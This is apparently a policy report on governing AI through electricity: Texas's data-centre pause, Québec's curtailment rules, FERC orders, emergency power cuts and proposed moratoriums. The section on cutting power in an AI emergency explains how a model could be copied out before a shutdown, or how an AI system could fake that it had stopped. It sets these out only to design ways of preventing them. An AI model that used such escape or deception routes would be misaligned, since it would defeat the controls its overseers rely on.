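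The queue is so large partly because requesting a connection costs much less than building a data centre. A developer that wants one site can apply for several and keep whichever connects first. Another may have land but no tenant, and hope that a place in the queue will attract one. At the abandoned rate of $50,000 per megawatt, fees for the data-centre requests would have totalled about $21 billion, and many applicants would presumably have withdrawn.

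Engineers must study speculative requests, and other customers may have to pay any stranded costs that result. Speculative requests also make the queue less useful as an early warning about AI, because an official using it to predict where the next frontier models would be trained would find mostly projects that may never be built.

ERCOT's answer is to study projects in groups. In June 2026 the commission approved the rules for the first group, called Batch Zero. Projects of 75 MW or more that meet certain financial commitments enter a single system-wide study, which identifies which projects are ready and what transmission they would need. ERCOT planned to notify applicants of their status in August and to finish the transmission plan in autumn 2027. The governor intervened four days before the notices were due.

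### The pause, August to November 2026

Greg Abbott, the state's Republican governor, had wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026 he was running for re-election while both Republican and Democratic rural communities fought data centres over electricity, pollution and water. In June he told the commission and ERCOT to make data centres pay for all the electrical infrastructure they needed. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Gleeson replied on 17 July, listing steps already under way and asking that the legislature give the agencies more authority.

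On 3 August Abbott (2026) ordered the two bodies to audit every data centre advancing through ERCOT's connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward". They were to refuse a connection to any project that did not comply. He cited no statute as his authority for the stop. Argus Media reported that ERCOT nevertheless suspended Batch Zero the same day and withheld the notices due on 7 August. By contrast, the commission had taken more than a year to turn Senate Bill 6 into connection standards.

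The pause was quick but imprecise, because Abbott's order named only data centres while ERCOT suspended a study that could also include factories and other large customers. The order did not affect data centres already running, and it had little immediate effect on computing capacity because the transmission plan for Batch Zero was not due for another year. A pause in the connection queue affects models that will be trained several years from now much more than those in training today.

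ERCOT told the commission on 14 August that the audit would take several months but fewer than nine, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). A week later, it was aiming to finish by December. Officials also warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

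The August order did not cover developers who built their own gas plants and stayed off the grid, because they needed an air-pollution permit but no ERCOT connection. On 21 September Abbott closed much of this gap by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater from construction sites, to stop approving data-centre projects. The pause was to last until ERCOT and the state's water-planning board had finished their audits. Abbott said the commission needed to consider information from the audit when deciding on permits.

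The second stop did not immediately halt all permitting. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and the FracTracker Alliance, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. An automated system had continued to issue construction permits for about a month. According to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium* (Hawking, 2026), the agency suspended permits for 17 data centres. It then shut down its entire electronic filing system and required paper applications so that staff would see each one.

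These 35 actions did not put 35 data centres into operation, because a stormwater permit lets a builder start moving earth but the site still needs a source of power. The failure shows how much a pause depends on ordinary administration. The agency had to recognise which applications were for data centres, and its software for approving permits automatically did not do that reliably. Officials would find it much harder to apply a rule only to sites that train frontier models, because those sites look the same from outside as other data centres.

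Abbott lost the election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium lasting until the legislature could pass new protections. Her campaign had called Abbott's version "a scam" on its website and said he would probably lift it just after the vote. On 13 November, his office notified the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the effects of data centres on communities. The agency had resumed its reviews by 17 November, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The agency soon approved several projects, including a SpaceX site with its own gas-fired power plant.

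ERCOT had told the commission on 5 November that it had enough responses for a meaningful analysis. This is consistent with the official explanation, so the timing does not prove that the pause was an election tactic. But ERCOT had not yet published the analysis. If the agency needed the audit's information to judge permits, as Abbott had written in September, resuming approvals when only the data collection was finished defeated much of the pause's purpose. Public Citizen made a similar complaint, pointing out that officials had neither shared the results with communities nor explained how they would use them.

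The November notice concerned environmental permits. Abbott's August order had separately made grid approvals conditional on the audit. ERCOT plans to deliver its full findings to the commission on 10 December and discuss them on 17 December. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, so developers have about two months to obtain environmental permits before she can impose her own moratorium.

Such quick changes are a serious weakness for AI governance. If one official can lift a restriction with a letter, a developer has good reason to wait, keep its land and prepare its next application. A foreign government would also have little reason to slow its own AI projects in return for a pause that might not survive an election.

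### What Texas asked about the computers

Abbott's audit required each project to report on five subjects:

- tax breaks and other public money;
- electricity use and any on-site generation;
- water use and cooling technology;
- noise, traffic and other effects on neighbours;
- ownership and controlling interests.

Neither these questions nor the disclosure duties in Senate Bill 6 cover what the computers would do. A developer could answer everything truthfully without naming its chips or computing customers, or saying whether it would train models. Of the disclosures in the energy governance plan described earlier, Texas asked only for who owns the site, and the owner may just rent the building to the company that develops the models.

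The audit did show that a grid connection can be a strong incentive to answer questions. Abbott justified the audit partly by saying that some data centres had not complied with an earlier state survey of their power and water use. In September ERCOT prepared to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), this time with the threat that a project could lose its chance to connect. By 5 November, 93% of 465 projects had responded, leaving about 33 that had not. The two surveys may have covered different companies, so the threat may not explain all of the improvement. A high response rate also does not show that the answers are true. Still, a state that added a question about frontier training to such a survey could expect most applicants to answer it.

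Passing those answers to an AI regulator could require a change in the law. Senate Bill 6 lets utilities share what applicants disclose about similar requests only with the commission and ERCOT, and it keeps commercially sensitive planning data out of public records. These protections encourage companies to be frank about their plans, but an agency responsible for AI safety would need its own right of access, even to information the state already held.

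ERCOT might have its own reason to ask about training, because sudden swings in an AI cluster's demand can disturb the grid. The commission adopted standards in July 2026 to prevent cascading outages (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Asking whether a site will train models would fit that work, although the answer would not show whether the models were dangerous. The legislature could next add such a question to state law when it meets in January. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the commission to ask then for wider authority over data centres.

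## Reducing or cutting power to a running data centre

Texas did not ask data centres what their computers were for, but Hydro-Québec singles out cryptocurrency miners and can order them to shut down almost completely at two hours' notice. Its rules respond to strain on Québec's grid, but they are also a working example of a power cut aimed at one kind of computing.

### Québec's rules for cryptocurrency miners

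Miners run computers that validate transactions on a blockchain, a shared record of payments, and receive cryptocurrency in return. According to The Logic, Hydro-Québec stopped issuing permits for new mines in 2018 and imposed a formal moratorium in 2023. The mines it supplies pay a special rate called Rate CB. Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) sets out the current terms and the changes the utility wants. The rate applies to any customer with at least 50 kilowatts of mining equipment, about what 40 H100 chips need.

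Miners get only non-firm service, which means that with two hours' notice, the utility can require a mine to reduce its demand to 5% of its highest level in the past 12 months. It can do this for up to 300 hours, or 3.4%, of each year starting in April. The utility gives notice by telephone or email, and if nobody answers, it treats the customer as having refused. A mine that exceeds the limit pays one Canadian dollar for each excess kilowatt-hour. A large mine normally pays 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus a monthly charge based on its peak demand.

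Hydro-Québec's *Rate for Cryptographic Use Applied to Blockchains* (2021) phased in the power cuts for many existing cryptocurrency mines, with up to 100 hours in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 a year after that. When Hydro-Québec asks a town with its own electricity network to reduce demand, the town can cut any load on that network and leave its miners running, because the utility needs only the total reduction.

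Miners have reasons to hide what they do, so the rules include penalties. The operator of a mine of 50 kilowatts or more must pay the full cost of its connection before work begins, according to Hydro-Québec. A customer who declares another use must also pay that cost if the utility finds them mining within five years of switching on, according to Hydro-Québec's French text. Electricity used without authorisation costs 18.767 cents per kilowatt-hour, over four times the normal price for a large mine, and the utility has proposed raising this to 50 cents. At today's prices, the operator of a 10 MW mine running all year would pay $16.4 million for unauthorised electricity instead of $3.8 million, before monthly charges.

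These terms would work less well on AI data centres. Under them, a curtailment order would require the 130 MW site in the Virginia example to drop to 6.5 MW. Ignoring the order would cost 123,500 Canadian dollars an hour, but the site's 100,000 chips would earn 200,000 US dollars an hour at the rental price used earlier. A miner stops because it earns far less than the penalty of one Canadian dollar per kilowatt-hour, whereas an AI developer could pay the penalty and still make money. The utility would therefore need a much higher charge or the right to disconnect the site. Even if the site complied fully, it would have enough power for 5,000 H100s, which could run many copies of a trained model.

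Inspectors can also recognise most bitcoin-mining machines on sight, because their chips can only mine bitcoin, whereas AI chips have many uses. Hydro-Québec's *Texte proposé pour le nouveau tarif visant les centres de données* (2026) proposes a higher rate for all data centres of 5 MW or more, without singling out AI. It defines data centres broadly, as facilities for storing, processing or distributing data. The text contains no clause like the one that lets the utility curtail miners for 300 hours. A data centre could claim a credit if the utility interrupted its supply, or asked it to cut back, for at least an hour.

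The new rates need approval from the Régie de l'énergie, Québec's energy regulator. The provincial government issued two decrees supporting them in early 2026, but a judge struck the decrees down on 26 October. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026), the judge reasoned that the government may express its concerns to the regulator but cannot impose an outcome. Hydro-Québec is still asking for the increases. The case was about prices, but a minister who told the regulator to have an AI site disconnected could face the same objection, unless a law had already given the minister that power.

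### Slowing the chips in Phoenix

A data centre can also reduce its power use without shutting down. In May 2025 Emerald AI, which makes software for managing data centres' power use, tested this in Phoenix, Arizona, with partners including Nvidia, Oracle and the local utility Salt River Project. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cluster of 256 chips in a commercial cloud data centre cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak grid demand. The software did this without batteries or hardware changes. In the test on 3 May, it lowered the cluster's power over 15 minutes, held it down, and then brought it back to the starting level without exceeding it, because exceeding it would have created a second peak.

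The software can slow chips down, pause jobs or give a job fewer chips. To decide which jobs to slow, it used labels that stated how much of its normal speed each job could lose, on average, during an event:

- none, for work that people are waiting for, such as a chatbot's replies;
- up to 10%;
- up to 25%;
- up to 50%, for work that can easily wait, such as some training runs.

Every job stayed within its limit. The test was small, though (the Virginia site would hold about 390 times as many chips), and Emerald AI has a product to sell. A single training run spread over 100,000 chips would also be harder to manage than a mix of small jobs, because the chips work in step and a few slow ones hold up the rest. Still, the basic method is sound, and big companies already sell this kind of flexibility. Google, for example, has agreed with American utilities to cut its data centres' demand by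 up to a gigawatt in total.

The Phoenix method would do little in an AI emergency. A 25% slowdown for three hours sets a training run back by at most 45 minutes. If the slowdown lasted throughout, the 29-day run at the Virginia site would take about 39 days. The labels also protect the wrong jobs for an emergency. A dangerous model that is answering users would stay at full speed, while a harmless university training run would slow by half. And because the data centre chooses what to slow, the utility would see total power use fall on its meter without knowing whether the dangerous job had slowed.

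An AI authority could ask data centres for a second set of labels, showing which jobs involve frontier models and which support hospitals or banks. Data centres that offer flexible demand already have to sort their jobs, so this would take little extra work. The labels would need to be checked, because a developer would have an incentive to mark its most valuable training run as essential to keep it powered.

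### Who may order a cut in the United States

The Phoenix cluster took part voluntarily. One of the main disputes in electricity regulation in 2026 was whether an American grid operator can require a data centre to reduce its power use. The question matters most in PJM's region. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres.

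In that order, one of the six issued on 18 June, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules appear unjust and unreasonable because they do not clearly set out how PJM and its utilities study service for large loads. It wants these studies to take 60 to 90 days and suggested treating new industrial and commercial customers of 50 MW or more as large loads. It also feared that without clearer rules PJM would lack the "ongoing visibility and operational control" it needs to keep service reliable.

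The order also covered services for flexible loads, which FERC defines as those "willing and able" to limit the power they draw from the network under certain conditions. FERC had already ordered such services for data centres that share a site with a power plant. One is an interruptible service that lasts until the utility finishes its network upgrades, and another provides a fixed amount of firm power (FERC, 2026). According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the reasoning is that a customer able to limit its use of the grid should not have to take full network service.

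Neither service would give an AI authority lasting control. The temporary one ends when the upgrades are complete, which may be around the time the data centre reaches full size. A site beside a power plant can stop taking electricity from the grid while its chips keep running on the plant's output.

FERC let the operators propose their own rules but pressed them to do so quickly. Sorg and Paullin (2026) write in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the commission stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but kept the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if they failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). FERC offered to extend the 60-day deadline by up to 90 days. The orders covered only the regional operators, and the law firm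 White & Case notes that FERC kept the wider rulemaking open for possible action in the rest of the country.

Under PJM's plan for the shortage of power plants, new data centres could connect without bringing new generation if they agreed to have their power reduced or cut first when supply ran short, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). FERC rejected all but two small parts of the plan on 9 October, partly because it considered the plan an intrusion on state authority. Ten days earlier, FERC had put on hold another of PJM's remedies, an emergency auction to secure power for data centres.

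FERC rejected PJM's plan for flexible customers in October, although it had asked for flexible services in June. The division of authority described earlier probably explains the difference, since the June order was about transmission lines, while PJM's plan would have cut off customers because of a shortage of generation. The October decision leaves the matter largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

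In an earlier case, PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could deny service to large loads it could not supply reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any legal requirement without this authority. The decision left PJM without clear authority to turn data centres away even when it cannot supply them reliably, and its claim to refuse one because of an AI model is weaker still.

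The operators' new proposals arrived on 16 November, the first working day after the 60 days and the longest extension FERC had offered ran out. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators filed reforms. Howland reports that PJM proposed the one-year review described earlier, while the others concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. Even if FERC approves all the proposals, operators will learn more about when a data centre can reduce its demand, but not about what it computes.

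During a severe shortage, PJM can order its utilities to shed a set number of megawatts, and each utility then decides which circuits to switch off. Outside such emergencies, state law and the retail contracts that state commissions approve are the most promising places for a rule on cutting off AI sites. Texas's Senate Bill 6, for example, required new large customers to install curtailment equipment. However, a state rule would reach only the data centres in that state, and a developer may be running the same model in several others.

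### Cutting the power in an AI emergency

Advocates of energy governance want governments to be able to cut power to a specific AI site if, for example, a model there is carrying out cyberattacks and the people in charge cannot or will not stop it. There is precedent for cutting off computers by type. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's state grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners during a winter electricity shortage. A grid company can measure a shortage, but it could not tell from its instruments that a model was dangerous.

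The closest power in American law is section 215A of the Federal Power Act. Once the President declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. The section covers physical and electronic attacks on the systems that keep the grid working, as well as natural events such as solar storms. It might justify disconnecting a data centre if an AI system running there were attacking the grid. The section would not apply to a model helping somebody design a pathogen, however strong the evidence.

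A new law would therefore need its own trigger. One workable version would require an AI safety authority to certify in writing that a named site was probably enabling serious and continuing harm, that the developer and cloud provider had failed to stop it, and that cutting the power was likely to help. The third condition would be the hardest to meet. The authority would usually need records from the developer or cloud provider to know which building a model is running in, and a company willing to hand over those records could probably stop the model itself.

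If the authority issued the order and the utility opened the breaker at the Virginia site, the site's batteries and generators would keep the chips running. Many data centres store enough diesel for a day or two. A large generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 130 MW takes about 35,000 litres, or a full road tanker, every hour. The police could easily stop the tankers, but the site would keep running until its stored fuel ran out. Some sites used mainly for training have little backup, because a training run can restart from its last saved copy, so they would lose power much sooner.

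An effective order would have to cover the site's batteries, generators and any power plant, so the authority would have to address it to the company that operates the building, whose staff can switch these systems off. The staff can also cut power more selectively than the utility can, because separate breakers supply each hall and often each row of computers. They could shut down one tenant's halls while the rest of the building stayed on. The authority would need to know in advance which halls those were and who was on duty to switch them off.

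The two hours' notice that Québec gives its cryptocurrency miners would let a developer save its work and move other customers' workloads to safety, but it would also leave enough time to copy the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in about 13 minutes. If the danger is that a rogue employee or an AI system acting against its operators will move the model, the order should require the operator to cut the site's outside network connections first.

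Large cloud services also spread their work over several sites. When one site fails, their software automatically sends users to another, so cutting power to a single building might only move the dangerous model elsewhere. To stop it everywhere, the authority would have to coordinate orders to several operators, perhaps in different states or countries. Disconnecting many sites at once would also carry risks for the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power together, and grid operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage back down. PJM would need warning of a big planned shutdown, and the risk to the grid is another reason to spread the shutdown over several minutes, as Emerald AI's software did.

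Protecting the other customers in the building would take preparation. Utilities already keep lists of hospitals and other users that they try not to cut off, but a hospital that keeps its records on a rented server in Virginia may not be on any Virginia utility's list. Data centres could keep a current list of such customers and test whether those customers' services can move elsewhere. A site that only trains one developer's models would be much simpler to shut down safely, so an authority could encourage developers to keep frontier work in separate halls.

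Requiring one body to certify the danger and another to cut the electricity would give some protection against political misuse, as would making the order expire after a day or two unless a judge renews it. The law could also require the authority to publish its evidence afterwards and allow companies to claim compensation if the order was wrong. These safeguards work only where courts are independent. In a country without independent courts, the government may already be able to disconnect a data centre without an AI law.

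Even a careful government would create a target for attackers by installing remote shutdown switches at every AI data centre. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton against the safety shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Someone who took control of the AI industry's switches could turn off its biggest sites at the same time. Switches operated by hand are slower but much harder to attack from a distance, and that added security justifies a delay of several minutes.

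### Stopping a model through its developer or cloud provider

The developer can usually withdraw a model in minutes by refusing new requests or sending them to an older version. It can also block a single customer. A cloud provider can suspend the developer's account, or block its network traffic while leaving the chips on, which preserves evidence in memory that a power cut would erase. Both work in every location the company controls, without anyone needing to find the building.

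| Who acts | What stops | Who else loses service | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | One model, or one user's access to it | Other users, if the whole model goes | The developer refuses or has lost control of its systems |
| Cloud provider | One customer's computers | That customer's own users | The customer owns its chips or rents more elsewhere |
| Operator of the building | Chosen halls or rows | Anyone sharing them | Copies of the model run at other sites |
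| Utility | The site's grid supply | Everyone in the building, if backup fails | Batteries, generators or a power plant keep the chips on |

Because of these advantages, an authority should go first to the developer and the cloud provider. A law could require both to be able to withdraw a model quickly and to practise doing so. The authority would reduce or cut the data centre's power if they refused or could not act. A court order and heavy fines might persuade even a stubborn company, but they may take days to have any effect, and a cyberattack could do most of its damage in that time.

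Manual power switches and electricity meters would matter most if intruders or an AI system had taken over the software that the developer and the cloud provider use to stop models. Staff at the data centre could still cut power to its halls by hand. If the software falsely showed that a model had stopped, outsiders could use the meter as a rough check, since a large cluster draws much less power once it stops. But the meter could not rule out a copy still running on a few dozen chips.

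A training run is the easiest case for a power cut. It needs thousands of chips in one or a few places, has no outside users, and can resume from a saved copy if the alarm proves false. A finished model in public use is harder to stop this way because it may run at many sites, and no single utility can stop a model whose weights are public. The authority to cut power in an emergency would therefore be most useful before release, when the developer is the only company that needs to be told to stop.

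Someone also has to decide when to restore power. Many data centres automatically restart their computers after an outage and resume the jobs that were running, so restoring power could restart the dangerous model within minutes. An emergency order should require staff to turn off automatic restarts before they reconnect the power, and to reconnect the halls one at a time.

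## The AI Data Center Moratorium Act and New York's one-year pause

A moratorium temporarily bars the approval or construction of new data centres. It works more slowly than cutting power to a running data centre, which is an emergency measure, by limiting how much computing power will exist in a few years. In 2026 American politicians produced two very different versions. A bill in Congress would stop construction nationwide until the country had, among other things, a law on AI safety. New York's governor paused environmental permits for large sites while officials studied their effects on the grid, water and air, but set no conditions on AI models.

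### The federal bill, clause by clause

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Its opening findings are mostly about the dangers of AI. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and name heads of AI companies who have said they would support slowing down if others did the same.

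The bill treats a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

- **AI use.** The site develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power demand.
- **Power.** The site has a capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers) or uses liquid cooling.

At the 1,180 watts per chip used earlier, 17 H100s bring a rack to 20 kilowatts. A GB200 rack holds 72 chips, draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Almost any large new building designed for AI would therefore meet the power test, and an official could confirm this from the engineering drawings. The AI-use test is harder to apply, because someone has to find out what the computers do, and the bill does not define "at scale". Connected sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not divide a campus into 19 MW pieces.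 But it could put the pieces in different towns, and then only the AI-use test would cover them.

From the day the bill became law, no construction or upgrading of an AI data centre could "commence or proceed". Work on half-finished buildings would have to stop, whereas the Texas pause held up only approvals. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones might count. If it did, developers could not get round the ban by installing better chips, as they could under a fixed megawatt limit.

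The ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and do not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth;
- new AI data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
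- affected communities can approve or reject them;
- they receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. These conditions would bind Congress less than they seem to, because a later Congress could repeal the Act.

Requiring approval before release would be a much stronger rule for models than anything in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but it would not cover a model that a company trained and kept for its own research.

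The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances, wages and jobs. To check this information, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The reports would not have to cover chips, computing customers or training runs. But the Secretary could also verify information about the moratorium itself, and whether a site falls under it can depend on whether it develops or runs AI at scale. This would give an energy agency legal grounds to find out what a data centre computes, which the Texas rules do not. The bill sets no fines, so the government would presumably have to ask a court to stop a developer who kept building.

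The last part of the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those listed above. Unlike current export controls, the ban would cover ordinary networking equipment and storage as well as advanced chips, and it would depend on the buyer's intended use, which is harder to check after a sale.

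Hardly any country could pass the test at first. The European Union's AI Act is detailed, but it does not require every AI product to get government approval before release or guarantee union jobs at data centres. Much would depend on how generously the Commerce Department interpreted "comparable". The export ban also has no end date, so it would continue after the United States passed its own laws and resumed building.

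S. 4214 would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes the laws it lists, and ban sending AI hardware to any other country until that country passes similar ones. Energy officials would inspect the sites, commerce officials would control the chips, and an agency that the bill does not name would approve the models. The bill does not cover cloud access, so a company in a barred country could still rent chips in an existing American data centre unless another rule prevented it, such as the November rule on Chinese customers.

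### What a 20 MW site could still train

A site with exactly 20 MW would fall just outside the power test. Under the assumptions used for the Virginia site, about 18.2 MW would reach its computers, enough for some 15,400 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 6.2 × 10^18 operations per second. They would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 188 days and one of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for extra duties, in 19 days.

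A court would probably treat a six-month run of that size as AI development at scale, so the AI-use test would cover the site. But officials would first have to learn about the run. The 20 MW threshold matters most for sites whose purpose nobody has established.

Existing sites are a bigger gap, because the bill lets them keep running. If the 130 MW site in Virginia were complete when the ban began, it could finish twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP a year on its original chips. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post written shortly before the bill appeared, argues that companies would put their money into better research using the chips they had. It estimates that even a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only months.

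The estimate is plausible, though it is not based on a calculation. In its first year, a ban would remove only the capacity due to open that year. Developers could also move chips from serving users to training, though they would lose some revenue. The Amazon estimate cited earlier suggests that running models uses far more computing power than training them, so frontier training might be one of the last activities affected. The effect would grow each year the ban lasted, particularly if developers could not replace their chips.

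### New York's order and the legislature's bill

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, making New York the first state with a statewide data centre moratorium. The order relies on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects before they approve projects. The Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must prepare one general study of data centres and hold a public hearing. Until the Department of Public Service delivers the final study, the state's environmental department must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centres, except those it had already judged complete.

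Hochul's press release (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*) describes a pause of up to one year. But the order contains no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), so a late study would prolong the pause.

The order applies to data centres that use or could use at least 50 MW. ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, a summary of the text, lists exemptions for sites primarily used for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and for Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium. Like a rule aimed at AI, these exemptions depend on what a site is used for, but they could allow a large training run at a research institute while blocking a data centre for streaming films.

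Hochul's stated reasons were electricity, water and cost. Data centres in the state's connection queue had requested nearly 12 gigawatts by May 2026, more than 8 of them in 2025. The order also warns of stranded costs and says the extra demand makes the state's clean-energy targets harder to reach.

New York's environmental department may require applicants to state in writing whether a project involves a data centre. The same requirement would have helped the Texas environmental agency, whose software kept issuing permits after the governor's stop. The New York pause does not cover local permits, so a developer who needs no discretionary permit from the department can proceed.

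The legislature had already passed a broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. The votes were 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would pause certain permits for one year for data centres of 20 MW or more. It would spare projects that had begun construction, while the order spares only applications that were already complete, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The bill would also add lasting duties on renewable energy, labour standards and payments to host communities, some of which would apply to data centres of 5 MW or more.

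On 2 December the bill had not yet reached the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). Hochul, who won re-election in November, has until the end of the year to decide on it, and her own pause remains in force until then.

*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July. Maine's legislature voted for one in April, but the governor did not sign it. The Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York, lists size thresholds of 1 MW in Virginia, 5 MW in South Carolina and 100 MW in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin. Wisconsin's proposal is unusual because it would also stop existing data centres from operating.

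| Size of site | Measures with this threshold | 10^26 FLOP on H100s | 10^26 FLOP on GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | S. 4214; New York legislature's bill | 188 days | 116 days |
| 50 MW | New York governor's order | 75 days | 46 days |
| 100 MW | Bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin | 38 days | 23 days |

A site just under New York's 50 MW threshold could therefore train a very large model in two and a half months, or less with newer chips. Hochul's order wasn't meant to prevent that, and 50 MW may be a sensible threshold for studying effects on water and the grid.

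In September Hochul announced transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements, which Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, describes as rules for data-centre developers and operators. They resemble the duties that the RAISE Act places on AI developers, but the July pause ends with the environmental study and does not depend on these requirements or on any assessment of AI models.

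### The votes of 3 November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the results. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres:

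- five full bans;
- twelve partial bans;
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine;
- two zoning rules;
- two requirements for voters to approve certain projects;
- two non-binding statements of opposition;
- one demand for financial guarantees.

They defeated another 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Seven of those were non-binding.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Four of its towns banned data centres above 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

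Voters complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise, land and pressure on the local grid. One Florida organiser said that "utility bills, data centers" come up "almost every time" (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). People also objected to having little say in where companies build. Some were concerned about AI itself, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions AI's effect on the economy alongside bills and land use.

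Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across these contests rejected data-centre development. That figure may overstate national opposition, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, often in places where people were already fighting a project. A statewide poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Neither figure measures support for a moratorium on AI safety grounds.

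The election changed the outlook in Congress. On 1 July a data center moratorium had little support there, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had just endorsed a federal pause (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Democrats then won both chambers (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). The Republican senator Josh Hawley urged colleagues to act on a moratorium before their party lost its Senate majority (Newsweek, 2026, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*). On 17 November leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*).

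S. 4214 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters would have to introduce it again. President Trump, whose administration wants data centres built faster, could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June, and it has nine cosponsors. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring that AI products not threaten "long-term economic and social stability", where the Senate text has "the future of humanity". The softer wording may appeal to members who doubt that AI could end humanity, but it would give an approval agency a weaker mandate to look for catastrophic risks.

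### The case for stopping construction

Sen. Bernie Sanders has always presented the moratorium as more than an environmental measure. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a February statement from his office, he accepted local concerns about land, water and electricity, then raised mass job losses and the possibility that AI could escape human control. His office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presents the pause as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up".

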